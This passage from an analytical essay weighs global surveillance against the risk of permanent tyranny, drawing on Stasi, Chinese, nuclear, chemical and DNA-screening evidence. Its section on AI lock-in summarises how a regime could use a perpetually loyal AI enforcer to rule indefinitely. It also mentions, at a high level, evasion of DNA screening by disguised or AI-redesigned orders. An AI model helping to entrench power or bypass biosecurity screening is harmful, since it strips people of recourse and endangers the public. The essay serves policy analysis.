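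These studies suggest that news of surveillance deterred a minority of readers, perhaps for only a few months. How much that matters depends on who those readers were, which page counts don't show. Losing a tenth of the students and journalists who study terrorism would be serious, while losing the same share of idle browsers would do little harm.

### The Stasi and trust

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. According to the BStU, the agency that kept its files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, or about one person in 60. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower figures for the 1980s, with around 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers, or about one person in 75.

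The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose them and generally turned volunteers away. A student could lose a university place or a worker a promotion because of an informer's report, and the relatives of dissidents often suffered too.

Lichter and colleagues study how informers affected trust by comparing neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government in Berlin decided almost everything, but each of the Stasi's district offices chose its own methods, so two such counties could have very different numbers of informers but otherwise the same policies. Simply comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones would not show what the informers did to trust, because the Stasi may have sent more of them to places that were already different.

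The researchers compare such neighbours. They also predict each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that the county's own peculiarities don't distort the result. They use a survey that followed East Germans from 1990, and sort people by where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell. The table shows the estimated effect of having about 1.4 more informers per 1,000 residents, which is one standard deviation. The average county had 3.8 per 1,000.

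| Outcome | Effect of about 1.4 more informers per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The income loss is about what one would expect from seven fewer months of schooling. The effect on trust is small, but it is striking that it was detectable at all, since the survey measured trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008.

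These results depend heavily on the method. In the raw data, people from heavily watched counties trusted strangers slightly more than other people did, and the relationship turns negative only when the researchers compare neighbours across borders. One possible explanation is that the Stasi sent more informers to trusting and prosperous places, which Lichter and colleagues consider consistent with their results. The comparison is less convincing if neighbouring districts differed in some other way. Two other studies also found harm from Stasi surveillance, but they relied on simpler correlations across regions, so they don't settle the question.

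East Germans had been able to read their files since 1992, before the trust questions were asked, so some people may have lost trust when they discovered who had informed on them. Voter turnout is better evidence that the surveillance itself did damage, because turnout was already lower in heavily watched places in 1990. The effects weakened over time and were smaller for people who were children when the Wall fell.

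The figures combine the effects of being watched and being punished. Lichter and colleagues find that much of the economic damage comes from people getting less education. They attribute this to lost trust, but the Stasi also kept suspects out of university, which a government that obeyed liberal rules would not do.

Daily life in East Germany was also less bleak than one might expect from the number of informers. Crooked Timber's *East German history* (2024) describes the historian Katja Hoyer's view that once emigration was blocked, most people got on with building their lives, in a society with a surprising amount of pluralism and disagreement. This is compatible with the statistics, because a government can measurably damage trust without destroying ordinary social life.

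### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police now use software for some of the work informers used to do. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with the purchase records of Chinese public security agencies. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought more of this technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

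Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the technology reduced protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible and not some general feature of high-tech cities.

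This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest, but it doesn't show how. People may have stayed at home out of fear, or the police may have detained the organisers beforehand. The unrest data come from news reports, so some protests may be missing. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The contracts helped the companies too. Within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software, including commercial products, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore improve surveillance technology and make it easier to buy in others.

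### AI surveillance in 2026

Democracies use much of the same surveillance technology as autocracies. Sania and colleagues found the features that make a system useful for repression in both, though they had expected those features to differ between the two. Their cases include Flock's licence-plate readers in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, the Sfera system in Russia, and a Chinese platform that police in Xinjiang use to flag people for investigation. In several kinds of state, agencies had given administrative data to law enforcement, and the rules were too weak to deter misuse.

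However, the researchers chose systems that already fitted a framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism, and they didn't compare them with well-run systems. The study shows how democratic governments can slip into authoritarian practices, but not how often they do.

American agencies can also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the news site 404 Media, calls this a way around the warrant requirement, and the Intercept reporter Sam Biddle says that a contractor in Virginia can now buy capabilities that people used to associate with the NSA. Ball gives the example of someone who links an anonymous TikTok account to a shop just once, to get a discount. A federal agency could then legally buy data connecting the account to the person's name and perhaps their home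 address.

Ball thinks that most people shrugged after Snowden's revelations, and that London's cameras changed little because nobody watches most of what they record. However, AI makes it possible to review that footage. Biddle reports that people across the political spectrum have turned against Flock's cameras, so indifference may not last once people notice what the software can do.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has raised the question of who should set limits on military use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a similar designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

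On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

There is a good case that a private supplier should not decide how a democracy gathers intelligence. But the company's conditions matter because the law has gaps, including the one for purchased data. If a contract is all that prevents mass surveillance, citizens depend on the goodwill of both the company and the government. The government could also switch to a supplier that asks for fewer assurances. In Pettit's terms, a law that courts enforce and voters control would protect people from domination much better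 than a contract.

### What surveillance might improve

Surveillance also benefits the people watched by protecting some of them from crime. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on CCTV and found about 13 per cent less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. A system that recorded everyone all the time would presumably reduce crime further, since offenders could not move to an unwatched street.

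Bostrom suggests that surveillance could allow milder punishment. Since the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, the certainty of one year in prison would probably deter more burglars than a one in ten chance of ten years. A government would still have to choose to shorten sentences. If it kept the old ones and caught ten times as many offenders, prisons would fill up.

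He also suggests that surveillance could raise trust, since people might deal more readily with strangers if they knew that cheats would be found out. The Stasi results don't refute this, because they measure the effects of a system that turned friends and colleagues into secret informers. A tag that everyone wears openly involves no such betrayal, but it would also record whoever the wearer was talking to, so nobody could keep a friend's secret.

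These benefits are hard to combine with the safeguards. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance only to prevent catastrophes, and a system limited to that purpose would do little to reduce crimes such as burglary. A system that enforced every law would reduce crime much more, but it would also enforce bad laws. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. If the police could have caught every offender, far fewer couples could have lived in a way that showed the law was wrong.

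### From partial systems to a total one

The studies may understate the effects of a global panopticon, because partial surveillance leaves people ways to avoid it. A Wikipedia reader worried about the NSA could use Tor or go to a library, and East Germans could still talk fairly freely in very small groups. Bostrom's tags would monitor people even in libraries and small private gatherings.

The Stasi study compares places with more and fewer informers, but none with zero. If the effect on income grew in proportion to the number of informers, going from none to the average would have cost each worker about €230 a month. That figure is already a guess because it extrapolates beyond the data, and estimating the effect of total surveillance would mean extrapolating much further.

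A panopticon that followed the rules Bostrom has in mind might do less harm, because it would not wreck people's careers as the Stasi did or suppress protests as China's police do. People may also get used to being watched, as they seem to have done after 2013. But that would not prove the surveillance harmless, because someone who has worn a tag since childhood has never had a private conversation and may not know what they are missing.

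The harm would also be very hard to measure. Lichter and colleagues needed lightly watched counties for comparison, and Penney needed the months before the revelations. Once a global system had run for a generation, no unwatched population would be left for comparison, so even well-meaning operators could not easily tell how much damage they were doing.

Of the harms of national surveillance, domination would carry over most directly to a global system, because it depends on who holds power and not on how people react. It would also be harder to escape. Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left East Germany, and the government had to build a wall to stop them. People under a global system would have nowhere else to go, so its rulers would not have to worry about losing them.

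## Permanent tyranny and the comparison of risks

A global panopticon would give a tyrant other advantages besides a population that cannot leave. Tyrannies have usually ended or softened because the ruler died, insiders turned on him, crowds rebelled, a foreign army arrived, or officials could see that people lived better elsewhere. Total surveillance under a single world authority would weaken all of these pressures. The result could be lock-in, a state so stable that it may never end. Anyone who proposes a panopticon as protection against a catastrophe therefore has to compare the risk of that catastrophe with the risk of another, permanent tyranny.

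### What has ended tyrannies

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature, from authoritarian ones, which mostly want to stay in power. Authoritarian government has been very durable, but the main totalitarian regimes were not. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both relaxed after Stalin and Mao died.

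Caplan thinks all three could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the leadership changed. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and in 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his own moderate reforms.

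Evidence that regimes usually survive a dictator's death does not necessarily contradict this. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime was still in place a year later. That measure counts the deaths of Stalin and Mao as stability because their parties stayed in power, even though their successors killed far fewer people. Geddes, Wright and Frantz also find in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that a crisis is especially likely when the dead ruler had concentrated great power in his own hands.

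Caplan doubts that better surveillance would solve the succession problem. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need for more surveillance. The real threat came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they reached the top. But Caplan may underrate a system like Bostrom's. Software could search everything a candidate had said to friends and family since childhood and block the promotion of anyone who had ever voiced a doubt.

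Regime insiders have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik's data on rulers between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Plotters have to talk to one another, and under total surveillance the ruler could listen. A security chief who ran the monitoring and could edit the recordings would still be well placed to stage a coup, but the country would then have a new tyrant with the same surveillance powers. Even without total surveillance, the fall of a dictatorship often doesn't bring freedom. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes and report that about half of all regime changes lead from one autocracy to another.

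Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest is growing as a cause of regime change. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition suggests that surveillance makes revolt harder. A world authority would make it harder still, because rebels would have no foreign government to arm them and no other country in which to regroup.

Caplan considers **foreign rivals and visible alternatives** the most important checks. Communist officials lost faith partly because they saw on their travels that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can avoid this by shutting itself off, as North Korea has, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world, falls behind, and may become weak enough for others to remove. So a totalitarian state has to risk either its future leaders losing faith or its rivals defeating it.

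*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) gives one reason to think closed regimes may fall behind more slowly than Caplan expects. Data from surveillance can help a state's AI researchers, whose work then improves the surveillance. But this applies to one industry and doesn't replace everything a country learns from trade and travel.

A world government would not face the choice because, like Bostrom's bad singleton, it would have no neighbours. Caplan adds that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, since each state would have to keep up only with other stagnant societies.

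### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5 per cent |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25 per cent |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3 per cent |
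| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |

Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and his history rests on three regimes. The numbers are mainly useful for showing what his argument depends on. Political unification raises the probability 250-fold, while surveillance is not on his list. The figures also imply that he gave the world at most a 20 per cent chance of becoming one country in that time, because a quarter of any higher figure would exceed his total of 5 per cent.

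*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than Caplan does because most long-lasting tyrannies would not last for ever. Caplan was estimating the risk of a tyranny that lasts a thousand years, not for ever, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger lay in what it might become later. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use an AI breakthrough to subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent that country from keeping the breakthrough to itself long enough to do so.

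### How AI could make a regime permanent

Later writers take the second possibility more seriously. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI systems rapidly improved their successors. It then describes how the winner could make a constitution last indefinitely:

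1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI authority over the machines that do the work of the police and the army.
3. Store copies in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted from it.

This would remove the problem of succession, because the original enforcer would never have to retire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one perfectly loyal model. Reliable lie detection, which researchers are trying to develop with AI, would also expose the silent sceptics whom Caplan thought surveillance would miss.

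A regime doesn't need all of this at the start. Forethought imagines leaders who can at first secure their power for only ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk were 20 per cent in the first period and halved in each later one, the regime would have about a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If it stayed at 20 per cent, the regime would eventually lose power.

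Forethought expects leaders to adopt surveillance, among other measures, in the early stages, because rapid technical progress would create real dangers for them to control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same path. Governments that fear terrorists with AI might watch everyone closely and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority, which might then become impossible to remove from power.

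*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure. The police cannot frighten a software agent into confessing, and automation could leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on perfectly obedient machines, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee obedience. But if a regime lost control of its AI, its citizens would not necessarily gain any control.

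### Moral error without a tyrant

A locked-in order could also do lasting harm even if everyone in charge meant well, by preserving mistaken moral beliefs. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people make mistakes about morality as they do about everything else, and discover them by hearing opponents and seeing how different ways of life turn out. He therefore wanted society to permit "experiments of living" as well as different opinions. As a warning, he gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he greatly admired, but who persecuted Christians because he sincerely thought they endangered society.

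Moral opinion also improves because some people break bad laws, as male couples did in England before 1967, or escape from them. Frederick Douglass fled slavery in Maryland in 1838, and his speeches and books helped turn northern opinion against it. Under a single world authority that permitted slavery, he would have had no free state to reach.

AI could slow moral change even if nobody intended it to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral defects that many people then did not recognize. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Each slows change in the others, so norms change more slowly across society. Forethought raises a related worry about parents who can choose their children's values.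 If moral progress depends partly on each generation growing up with somewhat different views, well-meaning parents could end it.

Defenders of a panopticon can reply that Bostrom's argument supports stopping only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, which would leave people free to experiment with religion, family life and politics. Mill himself thought governments could take precautions against crime, and suggested that sellers of poison should record each buyer's name, address and purpose. But he warned that governments can abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. Software that searches people's everyday activities for signs of a plot would give officials plenty of excuses to intervene.

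### A formula for the comparison

The whole comparison fits into one inequality. Total surveillance is worthwhile only if

**p × r × C > q × L + k**

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without surveillance, r is the share of that risk that surveillance averts, and C is the loss from the catastrophe. q is how much surveillance raises the chance of lock-in, L is the loss from lock-in, and k is the everyday loss of money, privacy and trust. The probabilities must cover the same period, and C, L and k must be in the same unit.

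Suppose a good long-term future is worth 100 units. The table below uses two invented sets of numbers and shows how far each input would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse the answer.

| Input | Set A | Reverses the answer | Set B | Reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20 per cent | Below 5 per cent | 5 per cent | Above 27.5 per cent |
| r | 50 per cent | Below 12.5 per cent | 20 per cent | No possible value |
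| C | 100 | Below 25 | 100 | Above 550 |
| q | 2 per cent | Above 9.5 per cent | 5 per cent | Below 0.5 per cent |
| L | 100 | Above 475 | 100 | Below 10 |
| k | 0.5 | Above 8 | 0.5 | No possible value |

In set A, surveillance has a benefit of 10 units and a harm of 2.5, so it is worthwhile. In set B, the benefit is 1 and the harm is 5.5, so it is not worthwhile, and it would not be even if the system caught every plotter.

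When C and L are equal and k is small, the comparison depends on whether surveillance lowers the chance of catastrophe by more percentage points than it raises the chance of lock-in. In set A, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 points and raises the chance of lock-in by 2. In set B, the figures are 1 and 5.

However, C and L may be far from equal. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and civilisation might recover from that within a century or two. If C were only 10 in set A, the benefit would fall to 1 and surveillance would no longer be worthwhile. The case for total surveillance is therefore much stronger when the threat is extinction than when it is one of the lesser disasters that the vulnerable world hypothesis also covers.

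L also depends on whether humanity can recover from the tyranny. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. A tyranny that ends with humanity's prospects intact is a dark age, and its L is far lower. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make L higher than C.

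If the panopticon required a world government, Caplan's figures would put q at 20 percentage points, the gap between his 25 per cent for a world with a single country and his overall 5 per cent. With C equal to L, a system that averted half the risk of catastrophe would then be worthwhile only if that risk was above 40 per cent. This is a rough use of his numbers, since they cover a thousand years and he didn't estimate the effect of surveillance itself.

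There are also reasons to think q might be small. If AI makes permanent rule possible without surveillance, for instance because rulers can design citizens who want to obey, surveillance is responsible for less of the danger. And if a catastrophe would drive frightened people towards a dictator, preventing it also removes some risk of lock-in, so q could even be negative.

The inputs also affect one another. Universal coverage, instant intervention and a lack of exemptions all raise r, but they are just what a tyrant would want, so they raise q as well. A panopticon that became totalitarian might then get worse at its original job. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news. (He grants that totalitarian states can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as the Soviet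 bomb programme was.)

The everyday harm, k, matters little in these examples because the losses C and L include the whole future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give C and L much lower values but keep k about the same.

### Whether safeguards would help

**Oversight of the watchers** is the most obvious way to lower q, but the judges and legislators who provide it would have to wear tags too. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI kept damaging files on members of Congress, whose job included supervising it, and a panopticon would produce such a file on everyone. If the overseers were exempt, the system would no longer watch everyone, and plotters would have a reason to seek those jobs.

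**Standby** systems, which governments would switch on only in an emergency, carry a risk that accumulates over time: a government could seize the system for good. If the chance of this were 1 per cent a year, it would reach 63 per cent over a century. To keep the risk over a century at the 2 per cent assumed in set A, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 5,000.

Divided control looks much better in theory. Suppose each keyholder, independently of the others, has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of failing to approve the system in a real emergency.

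| Who must approve | Chance that corrupt keyholders can switch it on | Chance that it comes on when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| All five keyholders | 0.001 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Any three of five | 0.9 per cent | 99 per cent |

Requiring all five keyholders to agree makes abuse very unlikely but leaves the system unreliable in an emergency. The three-of-five rule does better than a single keyholder at both preventing abuse and responding to emergencies. But these results depend on the keyholders being independent of one another, which would be hard to preserve. One party might win control of all five institutions, or whoever held the recordings might blackmail the keyholders. Rival states would be more independent keyholders, but there would be none under a single world authority. Bostrom says only that there may be no fundamental barrier to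 a system that resists abuse, and he treats its chances in practice as a separate question.

The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed **reciprocal transparency** in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras everywhere. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin thinks cameras will spread whatever the law says, and that laws reserving them for the authorities give everyone else only an illusion of privacy. If citizens can see what officials do, they can catch abuses. They can also catch people who spy on them at home, so Brin expects some privacy to survive.

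In a 2008 essay, Bruce Schneier called mutual transparency a myth because the idea ignores differences in power. The same information is more useful to the stronger side. If a police officer demands someone's identification, seeing the officer's in return does not make them equal, because the officer can search databases and make an arrest and the citizen can't.

Brin replied a few days later that unequal power is why citizens need to watch the powerful in return. He argued that people have won freedom by exposing what the powerful do, and seldom by hiding from them. Both men have a point. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of George Floyd's death contradicted the first police account and helped convict the officer who killed him. The video gave an ordinary citizen power only because prosecutors and a jury were free to act on it. Under a captured world government, citizens might see every abuse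 and still have no court to take it to.

A panopticon meant to prevent mass destruction could not safely let everyone watch every feed, because plotters could then study how the software chose its suspects, and anyone could look into laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Citizens could still watch the monitoring officers and see how many people they stopped and arrested. But the warning signs the software looks for would have to stay secret, so the public could not check whether a particular arrest was justified.

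### Never, or only as a last resort

Some critics think a panopticon would always do more harm than good. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's hypothesis, argues that creating one would probably be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. On this view, a state that watches everyone doesn't need to stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might even start them to keep its position.

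That may be true of most governments, but "always" is hard to defend. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, after several cities had been destroyed, the chance of devastation without drastic action might be 90 per cent. If surveillance could halve that risk, and permanent tyranny were as bad as devastation, surveillance would be the worse choice only if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny by more than about 45 percentage points. A critic could still argue that surveillance would avert almost nothing, that tyranny would be nearly certain, or that permanent tyranny is many times worse than devastation, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

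Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he warns that people have often believed they faced such doom when they did not. In the twentieth century, for example, countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often suffered famine. 80,000 Hours is more sympathetic to global cooperation, but says it is unsure how the risks of surveillance compare with the protection it offers.

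If total surveillance is a last resort, p must be the chance of catastrophe that remains after narrower measures have reduced it as far as possible. In set A, if those measures cut the chance from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, the benefit of total surveillance would fall from 10 units to 2, less than its harm of 2.5.

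## What makes a danger controllable without watching everyone

Narrower measures can make total surveillance unnecessary, but they work much better against some dangers than others. Targeted coordination among powerful actors has its best chance when a danger meets four conditions:

- **Few actors.** Only a small number of states, companies or laboratories can do the dangerous thing.
- **A chokepoint.** It requires a scarce input, or one that only a few suppliers can provide.
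- **A visible difference.** Inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from permitted ones.
- **Enough time.** Inspectors can find a violation early enough for others to respond.

### How each condition reduces monitoring

False alarms are much less of a problem when there are few actors. At the 0.1 per cent error rate that produced 8 million false alarms worldwide, testing 200 governments and 800 companies would produce about one, and inspectors could spend a year investigating it.

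A chokepoint lets inspectors follow objects instead of people. If a dangerous process needs a machine that only three factories make, inspectors can record where each machine goes and visit the buyers. They don't need to know anything about people who have never bought one.

Inspectors have to learn less when there is a detectable difference between permitted and forbidden activities. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent. An instrument can measure the percentage without revealing anything else about the plant. If the permitted and forbidden activities look identical, inspectors have to investigate people's intentions, which may mean reading their messages.

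How often inspectors need to visit depends on how long a violation takes and how quickly governments can respond. A cheater gains the most time by starting just after a visit, so the interval between visits plus the response time must be no longer than the violation itself takes. If the violation takes a year and the response takes three months, inspectors must visit at least every nine months. If the violation takes an afternoon, they would have to watch continuously.

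Bostrom's "easy nukes" meet none of the four conditions, since anyone could quickly build one from household materials and the work would look like tinkering. Most real dangers are somewhere between meeting all four and meeting none.

| Danger | Few actors? | Chokepoint? | Visible difference? | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Strong | Mostly | Usually |
| Large chemical stockpiles | Yes | Weak | Partly | Usually |
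| Small batches of chemical weapons | No | Weak | Partly | Rarely |
| Pathogens made from ordered DNA | No | Partial | Partly | Only before delivery |
| Training the most advanced AI | Yes | Strong | Partly | Probably |
| Using AI of a fixed ability | Not for long | Fades | Rarely | Rarely |
| AI research on code-breaking | For now | Temporary | Barely | Very little |
| "Easy nukes" | No | No | No | No |

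A danger can still be manageable if it fails one of these four conditions, especially if each violation does limited harm. Meeting all four may not be enough if governments have no good response to a violation.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known system of this kind. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors check the operators' records against what they find, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

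The agency sets its target time for detecting a loss by estimating how long a country would take to make a bomb from the material. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium could become bomb parts within weeks, so the agency aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth (8 kg of plutonium, for example) within a month. Spent reactor fuel needs chemical processing first, so the target is three months. The target for natural and low-enriched uranium is a year.

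In recent years, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards have involved about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year at roughly 1,300 facilities, and have cost around €150 million a year. A global panopticon would cost thousands of times as much, at Bostrom's estimate of $140 a person.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mostly checked what countries chose to declare, and Iraq took advantage of this. They visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings there secretly worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

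After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel between two inspections. Inspectors accounted for all the fuel that November, and the bombing that began in January 1991 interrupted the project. Iraq might well have failed to build a weapon in time anyway, but inspections about six months apart were far too infrequent for material that a country could use within weeks.

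The agency then widened its search. In 1992 its governing board asked countries to provide the designs of nuclear plants before building them. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cloths, which can pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium long after enrichment has ended. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, countries also declare uranium mines, some research and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can demand access to undeclared locations, often at 24 hours' notice. About 140 countries have brought such an agreement into force.

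These methods have found violations. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had given other governments 14 years' warning, but none found a response that worked. In Iran, surface samples revealed highly enriched uranium in 2003, but inspectors knew to look at the site partly because an exile group had exposed it the year before.

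Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Partial credit seems right, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. The record is still good evidence that a few thousand inspection visits a year can slow a dangerous programme and make it harder to hide.

### Chemical weapons

Inspectors have a harder job with chemical weapons, because some of the ingredients are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore lets companies make toxic chemicals only for permitted uses and in amounts that fit those uses.

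The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept inspectors at the plants that destroyed declared weapons for as long as the plants operated. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. In a normal year the OPCW also makes about 240 visits to commercial plants, out of about 5,000 that it may inspect. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they visit plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals more often.

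Hidden weapons have been a much bigger problem. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did between 1997 and 2025. Governments may have feared that a search would find nothing, or that the inspected country would demand one in return.

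Small groups are even harder to catch. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A plant inspection every 20 years wouldn't stop a group like that. The world can tolerate this weak chokepoint mainly because even a terrible chemical attack kills far fewer people than Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

### DNA synthesis screening

Biologists can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same. Screening software compares each order with the genes of dangerous organisms, and staff check who the customer is. This monitoring is continuous but covers only DNA orders.

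The main weakness of screening is its incomplete coverage. Members of the industry's voluntary screening group say they account for about 80 per cent of the market, but they would not necessarily stop 80 per cent of attackers, because an informed attacker would order from a supplier outside the group. Attackers could also bypass suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine.

Companies that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. So screening can improve quickly once someone looks for its flaws,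 but the improvement depends on every supplier installing the update.

Governments have been slow to require screening. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and the senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced an American bill in early 2026. That year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments needed to do, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*.

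DNA screening is probably the clearest case of a cheap, narrow control that governments have left unfinished. It would hinder many people who can't make DNA without a supplier, though it wouldn't stop an expert who can.

### AI chips

The most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply what is needed to make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules, controls items that have both civilian and nuclear uses. Each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

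Governments could control who buys AI chips more easily than who buys nuclear equipment, but they would find it harder to see what a buyer does with the chips. Enriched uranium has few uses and leaves physical traces, while a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films.

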